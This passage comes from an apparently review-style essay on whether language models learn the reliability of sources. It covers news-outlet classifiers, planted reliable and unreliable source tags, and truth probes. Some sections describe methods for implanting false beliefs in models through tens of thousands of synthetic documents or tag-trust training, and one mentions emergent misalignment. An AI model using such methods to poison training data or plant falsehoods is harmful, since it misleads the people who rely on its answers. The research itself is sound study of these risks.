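| Information used | Accuracy in 2018 (%) | Accuracy in 2020 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always guess "high") | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Articles alone | 64.4 | 67.9 |
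| Wikipedia page alone | 62.3 | 55.3 |
| Twitter profile alone | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Best combination | 65.5 | 71.5 |

Articles alone gave 92% of the best system's improvement over guessing in 2018 and 81% in 2020. But much of this information was also available elsewhere. Using everything except the articles, the 2018 system was still 63.1% accurate. Knowing only whether an outlet had a Wikipedia page gave 59.1% accuracy.

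The improvement is modest in absolute terms. In 2020, classifying outlets from BERT's vectors got about 16 more in every 100 right than always guessing "high" would have. This is evidence that articles contain some information about factuality ratings. But Baly's team had also trained BERT further on 30,000 labelled articles from 298 other outlets, so the result doesn't show that BERT had learned to extract that information from predicting text alone.

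Some of that information is not style, since the 2018 article features included topic and the number of Facebook shares and comments. The team also counted satirical sites as having low factuality, so a classifier that recognised satire would label those sites correctly from their genre.

Political leaning may also help a classifier predict factuality. A classifier using BERT's vectors predicted whether an outlet leaned left, right or neither with 79.8% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for guessing, so political leaning was much easier to predict from the articles than factuality. Baly's team note that extremely partisan outlets often have low factuality. A classifier could use this association without detecting any factual errors.

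### Recognising the outlet

Other studies classify single articles and report much higher accuracy. They usually give every article its outlet's rating, because checking thousands of articles by hand would take too long. A classifier trained on some of an outlet's articles and tested on others can then succeed by recognising the outlet and assigning the rating it learned in training.

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues trained classifiers to separate articles from reliable and unreliable outlets. They compared the classifiers' accuracy when the training and test articles came from the same outlets with their accuracy when the outlets were different. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

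| Classifier and input | Same outlets (%) | New outlets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts, title only | 77.5 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 |

RoBERTa's error rate rose from 3% to about 20% when it was tested on new outlets. Its 80.4% accuracy on these outlets is an average over five ways of dividing the outlets, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the result depended heavily on which outlets were in the test. The average is still well above 50%, which suggests that unreliable outlets have something in common that a classifier can learn. It is unclear whether that is careless reporting, shared politics or a preference for certain stories.

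Outlet ratings also make poor labels for individual articles. One article in the data, from the *Daily Mail*, reports that the politician Roy Moore had sued the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. Zhou and colleagues consider it reliable and very similar to the BBC's coverage, but it is labeled "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* has a low rating. If a classifier could detect accurate reporting and called this article reliable, its answer would be scored as an error.

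The largest recent study probably has the same problem with familiar outlets. McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, used 1.4 million articles from 579 websites, which they sorted into higher and lower quality by combined expert ratings. ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, reached 87.4% accuracy. But the sites averaged about 2,400 articles each, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each site's articles together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the split was random, nearly every site appeared in both.

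Their simpler classifier is more informative about style. It used 194 features, mostly counts of grammatical structures and of types of name (people, organisations, dates). It scored 73.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so grammar and the density of names evidently differ between the two groups. However, these features could also reflect an outlet's house style, and McElroy and colleagues point out that their method does not check whether articles are accurate.

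*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest score, which comes from an earlier experiment it reviews on articles about the war in Ukraine. RoBERTa distinguished five propaganda outlets' articles from mainstream news with 99.7% accuracy, and a classifier using weighted word counts reached 98.5%. Faye and colleagues suspect that such classifiers would do worse on other datasets.

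The two collections covered similar topics but differed in genre. An automatic classifier labelled more than three-quarters of the propaganda as opinion, and the proportion of straight reporting was over six times higher in the mainstream collection. A classifier separating the two collections could therefore have got many articles right by telling opinion from reporting. It was probably not detecting falsehood, because annotators labelled no more than about 30% of a French sample of the propaganda as "false information".

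More capable models can assess an outlet in other ways. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a system built on Llama 3.3 70B assessed features of individual articles and combined them into a rating for the outlet. It gave the expected rating to 55 of 60 outlets, using articles too new for Llama to have seen in training. Llama could still have drawn on what it had learned about an outlet's reputation, since news articles often name their own outlet.

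Some evidence of a publisher's reliability lies outside its text. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), a classifier that used only article text found 39 of 171 unreliable sites, while one that also used data on how people shared the sites' links found 101. The text classifier was at a disadvantage because it was given only the first 512 tokens from each site. But *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) predicted factuality from the links between websites, without using any article text, and reached an F1 of 85%.

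### True and false statements in the same style

People often write differently when they are lying, and stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, has had some success in detecting this. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested detection on true and false text with almost the same style. They used Grover, a language model trained on news, as the detector and trained it further on examples from each test.

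In one test, researchers reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by removing some instances of "not" or "no" and adding others. In one article, a senator's statement that a disability law was federal law became a statement that it was not. Each altered article kept the same number of negations, so counting them would not reveal the changes. With two statements reversed, the detector Grover distinguished altered articles from originals with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With ten reversed, its accuracy was only 65%.

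In another test, Grover wrote short answers to questions about CNN articles, and people labelled the answers true or false. The detector was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of its accuracy came from length, since false answers tended to be longer because a single false statement made the whole answer count as false. A classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time, and the detector's accuracy dropped to 62% on short false answers.

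When Schuster's team added one machine-written sentence to the end of a human-written article, the detector caught the addition with 95% accuracy, so the low scores do not mean that it was too weak to notice a small piece of text. It was far better at detecting whether a person or a machine had written a sentence than whether the sentence was true.

People had similar trouble without outside information. One volunteer who judged the CNN answers from the text alone had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. This is weak evidence because there was only one person in each condition, but it fits the other results.

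A current model would probably recognise many of the reversed statements, because it knows more about the world than Grover did. But it would be relying on knowledge of the facts, which a reader judging only by style doesn't have. Schuster's team tested individual claims rather than publishers, but their results show why the link between style and reliability may not last. The link depends partly on careful and careless writers producing different prose, and a language model can give both the same prose.

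### A missing test

The most useful test of whether language models track reliability would examine a model's activations as it reads unlabelled articles from reliable and unreliable publishers, matched for topic and style. A limited search of work from 2025 onward found no such study. The closest was *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examines a model's activations but puts different outlets' names and logos on identical articles, so it tests the effect of reputation. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had models judge 7,715 news sites from the text of their homepages, but it studied the models' answers and explanations rather than their activations, and a homepage usually names its site.

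The experiment could use reports of the same events from outlets with known error rates and similar politics. A language model could rewrite every report in one style and remove the outlets' names, without changing the claims. Researchers would then train a probe on some outlets and test it on others, so that it could not rely on memorising individual outlets. If the probe still separated reliable from unreliable outlets, it would have to be using the claims or the choice of details, since little else would differ. Comparing its scores before and after the rewriting would also show how much its performance depended on style.

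## Reliable and unreliable sources planted in the training data

Style, politics and reliability are hard to separate in real news, but researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the sources. They decide how often each source is right, write all of them in the same style and train a model on the text. This is close to the experiment with two identical-looking journals proposed in the first section.

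### Two random strings as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained questions and answers that used only the aliases, and one-line definitions that each linked an alias to a name.

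Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that stood for its source. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and those with the other never did. The tags in this table are examples, since every run used new ones.

| Stage and source | Definition | Question and answer in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, reliable tag | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
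| 1, unreliable tag | plmokn abc Socrates | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
| 2, reliable tag | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2, unreliable tag | plmokn qwe Curie | None |

The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to answer each question from what it had stored, without the definition in its input.

The second stage used new aliases and different people, and it contained only definitions, this time correct under both tags. The team then asked Pythia six questions about each person, such as when they were born and what they did. Pythia did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag, whereas a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both groups. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with its own tags, aliases and division of the people into groups.

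Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do so. The second stage included no questions, so it did not reward the model for treating the two kinds of definition differently, and the model learned to predict both equally well.

The definitions all had the same format, and the tags, like the hashed web addresses, were random strings, so neither style nor reputation can explain the result. The model must have learned from how well each tag's earlier definitions fitted other documents, because the tags differed in no other way.

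### When the effect appears

The team also asked the model directly to name the person behind each alias ("What is the name of xyz?"). Accuracy was lower on this question, but the gap between the tags was wider.

Some second-stage definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen before. On the same question, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, although a tag with no record should have come somewhere between the reliable and unreliable tags. If the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag but not to favour the reliable one, that would explain a tie between the new and reliable tags, but not the new tag's lead. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They say they are unsure how to explain the discrepancy.

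Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the team also varied how often each tag's definitions were correct. In one version, 95% of the reliable tag's definitions were correct and 95% of the unreliable tag's were incorrect. The model still absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. When both tags were right half the time, the model did not use the tags and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers.

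In these tests, the two sources' error rates added up to 100%, so a source that was right 95% of the time was always paired with one that was right 5% of the time. A source that is wrong 95% of the time is very informative, because a reader can assume the opposite of what it says. The team did not pair a source that is usually right with one that is right half the time, which would be a closer match to careful and careless journals.

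The effect depended strongly on the order of words in the definitions. It was clearest when the person's name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the alias came after the name, the model could hardly name the person behind an alias, and the tags made no difference on that question. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". With the order "alias, name, tag", the effect was weaker and appeared only on the ordinary questions. In that order, the model predicts the name before it reads the tag, so the tag can have little influence on what it learns from the name.

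In the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Some of this growth may reflect general knowledge, because recognizing a wrong definition requires knowing, for example, that Socrates was not British. The team also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. In Pythia, it also appeared, apparently more weakly, with questions about films, books and other creative works.

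The effect can also occur without prior knowledge. A much smaller transformer, trained from scratch on a toy version in which aliases stood for numbers, showed a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 runs. An image classifier showed it too, with a pattern of black and white squares as the tag. The effect therefore does not require the model to have any concept of a source.

### Possible mechanisms

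One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient g of an example is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise its loss (the training penalty) fastest. Training on a definition moves the weights a small step η in the opposite direction, and this changes the loss on a related question by approximately

Δ loss(question) ≈ −η g_definition · g_question

If the gradients for a definition and a question both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3, a training step of 0.1 on the definition lowers the loss on the question by 0.03. With a cosine of 0.1, the same step lowers it by only 0.01.

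Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these cosines on second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. Definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag, so the first stage had changed what the model would learn from each source.

But this measurement comes close to restating the effect, because if learning a definition helps the model answer questions, the gradients must be aligned, at least for small steps. It is harder to explain why the first stage produced the alignment. The team suggests that training on small batches favours weights for which different batches have similar gradients. In support of this, the effect weakened as batches grew and almost vanished when each batch contained nearly all the data. But accuracy on everything else fell too, so the test is inconclusive.

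Under the other proposal, selective retrieval, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learns to retrieve mainly the ones stored like reliable definitions. To look for signs of this, the team trained linear probes on the model's activations as it read a question about an alias, to identify which tag had introduced that alias. The probes succeeded when definitions had the order "alias, tag, name" but did no better than chance with the standard order, although the tag effect occurred in both.

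The information may still have been present in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a source's record can affect how much a model learns from it without leaving a trace that a linear probe can detect when the model later uses what it learned, so looking for credibility only in activations could miss this effect.

The tags may simply have come to mean "is" and "is not", since every statement with the unreliable tag was false in the main experiment. The team tested this by running only the second stage, with those words in place of the tags. Pythia absorbed the "is" statements better on questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where a person lived. The random tags affected both kinds of question, so learned negation probably isn't the whole explanation.

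### Agreement with the majority

In the tag experiment, the definitions that agreed with other documents were also the correct ones, but on the web, many documents can agree on something false. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied agreement by itself by using biographies of 1,000 invented people, for whom no version of the facts is true.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies, each beginning with the name of a made-up newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups. For some people, the training data also included biographies with no named source, which supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, it had only one biography from each group and nothing to settle the conflict.

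Li and colleagues measured which version the model had learned by giving it pairs of conflicting statements about the second set of people and counting how often it assigned each group's version the higher probability. When the extra biographies had supported both groups equally, the model rated each group's version more probable about equally often. When they had mostly supported one group, the model also rated that group's version of the unsettled facts more probable more often. The model had learned which newspapers tended to agree with other documents and applied this to new claims.

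It also preferred some styles to others before anyone planted a source. When the conflicting biographies differed in style, the model preferred the version from newspaper-style text to the one from social media posts in 60.7% of test statements, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred newspaper style to novel style by a similar margin (63.9%), and correct spelling to poor spelling (59.5%). It had almost no preference between newspaper and scientific styles. Pythia 6.9B preferred newspapers to social media much more strongly, at 77.3%.

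The original test statements were short and plain. When the team rewrote them in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it was not simply favouring text that resembled the test statements.

Li and colleagues suggest that both preferences have the same origin. If formal text agrees with other text more often in ordinary training data, a model could learn to favour formal style just as it learned to favour the planted newspapers. They cancelled or even reversed existing preferences by changing which kind of text agreed with the majority, which shows that such preferences depend on consistency and can change. The team had no control over Llama 2's original training data, so the experiment cannot establish how the model first acquired its preferences.

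If the hypothesis is right, a model prefers formal style because it has learned to use it as a proxy for reliability, and this proxy would fail on the article about zinc and malaria.

Consistent falsehoods are a problem even without named sources. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every incorrect one that his program could have written:

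share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(incorrect_i))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Summing over all incorrect solutions matters because a model that assigns 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones would rank the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and most of the shortfall from 50% was due to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models therefore did not tend to reject errors that were as regular as the truth. One exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication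 in a problem. The correct solution's share was then 55.6%, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

These models were tiny and trained only on the problems, whereas a large model might detect that a false rule conflicts with the rest of mathematics. But for claims that few other documents mention, even a large model may have little evidence besides the source. A group of sources that repeat the same falsehood could then build up the kind of record that made the reliable tag effective. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this risk, giving conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples.

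### Junk data and a label for useful text

A source label can also help determine which facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of information each model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after roughly 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

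Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk data to the training text. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies of a limited set of people, and the other seven-eighths was junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. With 200,000 people in the useful set and 100 exposures to each, there would be 20 million useful biographies and 140 million junk ones, or an average of 1.4 junk biographies for each person in the pool. The paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven, but at either rate the model saw each junk fact too rarely to learn it.

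With 100 exposures to each useful fact, models trained with junk data stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without it. A model with 100 million parameters, for example, would store about 5 million bits instead of about 100 million. More training narrowed the gap, but even after 1,000 exposures, the models trained with junk stored less useful knowledge than those trained without it did after 100.

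When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the models stored half as much knowledge from the biographies as they did when trained without junk. Without the token, they stored only a twentieth as much. When the models saw each biography 300 times with the token, the junk no longer reduced what they stored. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and stress that nothing in the training data explained what it meant. Labelling the junk instead also worked, so the models only needed some way to distinguish the two kinds of text.

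This synthetic result is the basis for the suggestion that web addresses help models to prioritise useful sources, but its junk biographies were as accurate as its useful ones. They differed only in that their facts hardly ever came up again. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. The token therefore marked facts that would recur, whereas the tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment marked claims that fitted other documents. A site that kept repeating the same false claims would count as useful if recurrence were the test.

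### Documents labelled as false

A model might not need to learn a source's record if the document contains a statement that it is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false beliefs in language models. For each false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that presented the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

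The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer's decision not to join a rival league. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The team called the most absurd ones "egregious", such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training, the model usually stated the false claim when asked, used it in related tasks and defended it in an argument, although these effects were less robust for egregious claims.

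Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another added a summary of the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". All three weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could interpret the warnings, since it easily classified the documents as false when the team asked whether they were trustworthy, but it did not apply that classification when learning from them.

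The same was true of less explicit signs. Before this training, Llama rated most of the unmarked documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with warnings, yet it still came to believe their claims. Afterwards, it rated the documents on its implanted topic as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The change in belief apparently changed how the model judged the source, much as people judge a source by whether they agree with what it says.

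Signs of authority made little difference either. The team rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent, and the model's measured belief in the claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests. This resembles the preference for formal text in Llama 2, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

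These results seem to conflict with the tag experiment, in which a meaningless string affected learning, but the rest of the training data probably explains the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of questions whose answers contradicted the definitions marked with the unreliable tag, so absorbing those definitions made its predictions worse. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the model could interpret the warnings, but nothing in its new training data penalised it for treating a document with a warning as true.

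Repetition also differed, since each alias had one definition, while each false claim appeared in tens of thousands of documents that agreed with one another. Slocum and colleagues found that this agreement and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Even in the tag experiment, the unreliable tag only weakened learning. The model partly absorbed the definitions marked with it during the first stage, which made the model slightly less accurate than having no definitions at all. An experiment could test whether a model can learn to take warnings into account during training by placing them first on false claims that other documents contradict, and then on new claims.

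One kind of label did prevent belief. The team trained the model on conversations instead of documents, each starting with an instruction that gave the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. When the team removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training affected a role the model was playing, not its ordinary beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had less need to store the claims because it could copy them from the instruction. Putting a summary of the false account and a request to pretend at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not prevent it for every claim.

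A model can also learn to believe whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to do this with false statements. After two rebuttals, these models still held to the false statement in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Without such training, models seem to give little weight to the reliability of sources in their prompts. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.03 between a source's reliability and how far its claims changed a model's answers.

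After training models to trust the tag, the researchers also measured how strongly the activations marked a statement as false. For the original model, the average was 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 outside it. For the trained models, it fell to almost zero inside the tag and to between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it. The method was calibrated on the original model and may be less accurate on the trained ones. If the readings are right, learning to trust the tag also made the models less likely to register falsehoods outside it.

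## The hypothesis that models group speakers by truthfulness

In the planted-source experiments, a tag or a newspaper's name marked which documents shared a source. Most web text has no such marker, and few authors write about enough subjects to build a broad track record. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that models overcome this by grouping authors, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). If authors who are usually right have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can learn to recognise the group and apply what it has learned about the group to a new author.

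Joshi and colleagues call a source such as the BBC an agent, and a group of similar agents a persona. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) had already argued that a model predicting text can infer properties of whoever probably wrote it. The persona would replace the domain in the first section's sum over domains.

This hypothesis would make truthfulness a property of a kind of speaker. Suppose the training text contains both "zinc cures malaria" and "zinc does not cure malaria". A model that represented the truth of single claims would mark the first as false whoever made it, whereas one that represented only personas would predict the second in text that resembles a health agency's and the first in text that resembles a miracle-cure forum. The persona model would also predict true statements about malaria from an unfamiliar health agency, because similar agencies make true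 statements about vaccines. Like Llama 2's bias toward formal text, this grouping would fail on the false journal article about zinc unless it depended on more than style. Joshi and colleagues leave open which features define the group.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

If a model infers a persona before it answers, its activations on the question should show whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with questions from TruthfulQA. A second model judged whether each answer was truthful. Linear probes then learned to predict these judgements from Alpaca's activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

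Over 20 random splits of the questions, the best layer gave an average F1 of about 65%. The margin over guessing is small. In a related test, the probes' best accuracy was about 70%. Only 39% of Alpaca's answers in that test were truthful, so always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time. The probes beat chance in five of the six largest question categories, so they did not depend only on topic. But Joshi and colleagues think the probes probably detected the question's style or a false presupposition. A question such as "How quickly does zinc cure malaria?" tends to elicit a false answer, and a probe could learn to recognise such questions without any representation of a truthful speaker.

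The probes also beat chance in very early layers, which is another reason to suspect that they respond to wording. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. The problem disappeared by the middle layers.

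Question difficulty could explain the result too. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts a model's success. They gave the questions to a separate encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many answers, and trained a classifier on the encoder's vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random question Llama answered correctly above a random one Llama got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, although it had no access to Llama's activations.

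On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89, only 0.06 more than the classifier. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58. Much of the probe's original score therefore came from learning which subjects Llama was good at. The remaining gap of 0.12 suggests that Llama's activations also contain some information about which questions it can answer correctly.

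Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *No Answer Needed*. Their question-only probes, trained on trivia, also predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would correctly answer other sets of factual questions. But a model can represent whether it is likely to answer correctly without inferring anything about a speaker. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations before an answer encode both the model's chance of success and how hard people find the question. Running Seo and colleagues' small encoder on TruthfulQA would show how much of the 65% comes from the questions.

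### Training on true answers

Joshi and colleagues next fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The test questions concern different facts from the training questions. For example, a model can't infer whether one day's weather reflects the climate from learning that blood type does not affect personality. The team also trained versions on untruthful answers and, as controls, on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The last column gives results on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench.

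| Fine-tuning | Truthful on TruthfulQA, automatic judge (%) | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human judges (%) | Truthful on BIG-bench, human judges (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The improvement extended to whole categories that the team had left out of training, and training on a quarter of the questions produced the full benefit. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out something the model had already learned. The controls make it unlikely that practice at answering questions was enough to produce the improvement.

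Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. A model could do better by learning to contradict the question, a habit the control datasets would not teach. On BIG-bench, which is a better test of whether truthfulness carries over, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of more than 10 points. Untruthful training lowered the score by 23 points, so there is stronger evidence that a tendency to repeat popular errors carries over than that truthfulness does.

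### An arithmetic world with truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations attributed to invented agents, so that they could control what each agent said. Each equation starts with its agent's name, as in "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Truthful agents use the true meaning of each operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

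In one experiment, two agents were truthful and two were untruthful. In the comparison condition, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. Linear probes used the model's activations at the equals sign to predict whether its answer would be true, for operators the probes had not been trained on. The probes scored higher when the model's training data contained a truthful group, and their scores varied more between runs when it did not.

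Another experiment tested the model's answers for agents on an operator they had not used in training. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in training, while D, E, F and G used only three. D was wrong about all three and G was right about all three. When A and B were truthful and C was untruthful, the model's answers on the fourth operator were mostly true for G and mostly false for D. When A, B and C were each right about only two operators, the model tended to answer falsely for G. The agent that most resembled G was wrong about the fourth operator, and the model apparently based its answers for G on that agent's.

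A model can therefore use an agent's record to predict its behavior on a new subject if other agents behave consistently across subjects. But the experiments concern agreement more than truth. In the four-agent experiment, one pair of agents agrees on one set of meanings and the other pair agrees on another, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would produce the same kind of training data. The model can learn from the equations that there are two groups, but not which group is right. The agents' names also made them easy to identify, much like the tags that marked reliable definitions.

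Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation that doesn't require recognisable speakers. In their toy data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so telling them apart helps predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. A model that learns this way could judge whether a text is truthful by comparing the text's earlier claims with memorised facts, whatever the style.

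### The speaker's beliefs and the truth of a claim

In the arithmetic world, the model seemed to represent both the true and the false answer. Probes on its last layer identified the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, whichever agent the equation named. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached at most 48%. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona. They did not alter the activations to test this, but if they are right, the model represents more than the speaker's type.

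Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a similar separation in Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned it to play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin, and used a truth probe to score false claims that each character would have believed. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true statements average 1. The training raised the scores by only 0.05, although the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. When challenged, it defended the claims only 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

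For comparison, the team tested a version of Llama with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The probe's scores for false claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in this version. The role-play tests used different claims, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows that training can change the probe's scores much more than ordinary role-play did.

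A model can evidently speak as someone who believes a falsehood while its activations still mark the claim as mostly false. This is hard to explain if truthfulness is only a property of the speaker. But the character had some influence, because claims it would believe scored higher than equally false claims on the same topics that it would reject.

The influence can be much stronger in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers took a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, and replayed it to a Gemma model. The model's factuality readings reversed for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions, whereas a truthful or untruthful persona should have affected both.

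### Changes of register, specialty and corpus

If truth probes depend on the prose of careful speakers, they should fail when the prose changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tested this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), using 500 US medical licensing questions from MedQA. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four registers. A textbook question about the causes of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical-note register.

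The team trained linear probes on the textbook versions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The correct and wrong answers to each question were in the same register, so a probe that recognised only register would have an AUROC of 0.5. The probes averaged 0.775 on new textbook questions. The team then tested them under the following changes.

| Change from the training questions | Drop in AUROC | Share of the lead over guessing lost (%) |
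| --- | --- | --- |
| New medical specialties | 0.031 | 11 |
| A patient's plain wording | 0.047 | 17 |
| Internet slang | 0.079 | 29 |
| Clinical notes | 0.144 | 52 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 | 44 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 | 76 |

Mishra and colleagues call the probes largely robust to register, but on clinical notes the probes lost half of their advantage over guessing. The comparison with other corpora also makes changes in register look less harmful than they are. For each register, the team reported the layer that scored best on the test questions, while for the other corpora it used the layer that had worked best on textbook questions. When the team chose the layer from textbook questions for the registers too, the average drop was 0.160, larger than the drop on MMLU-medical.

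Some of the loss came from a lack of variety in training, since probes trained on all four registers scored 0.061 higher on the three non-textbook ones. The original probes also partly worked on 84 questions written by members of the public, scoring about 0.70 and 0.68 in the two larger models but only 0.61 and 0.54 in the smaller ones.

The near-failure on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers worded the wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned what a wrong answer in MedQA looks like, which would not help them recognise false claims elsewhere.

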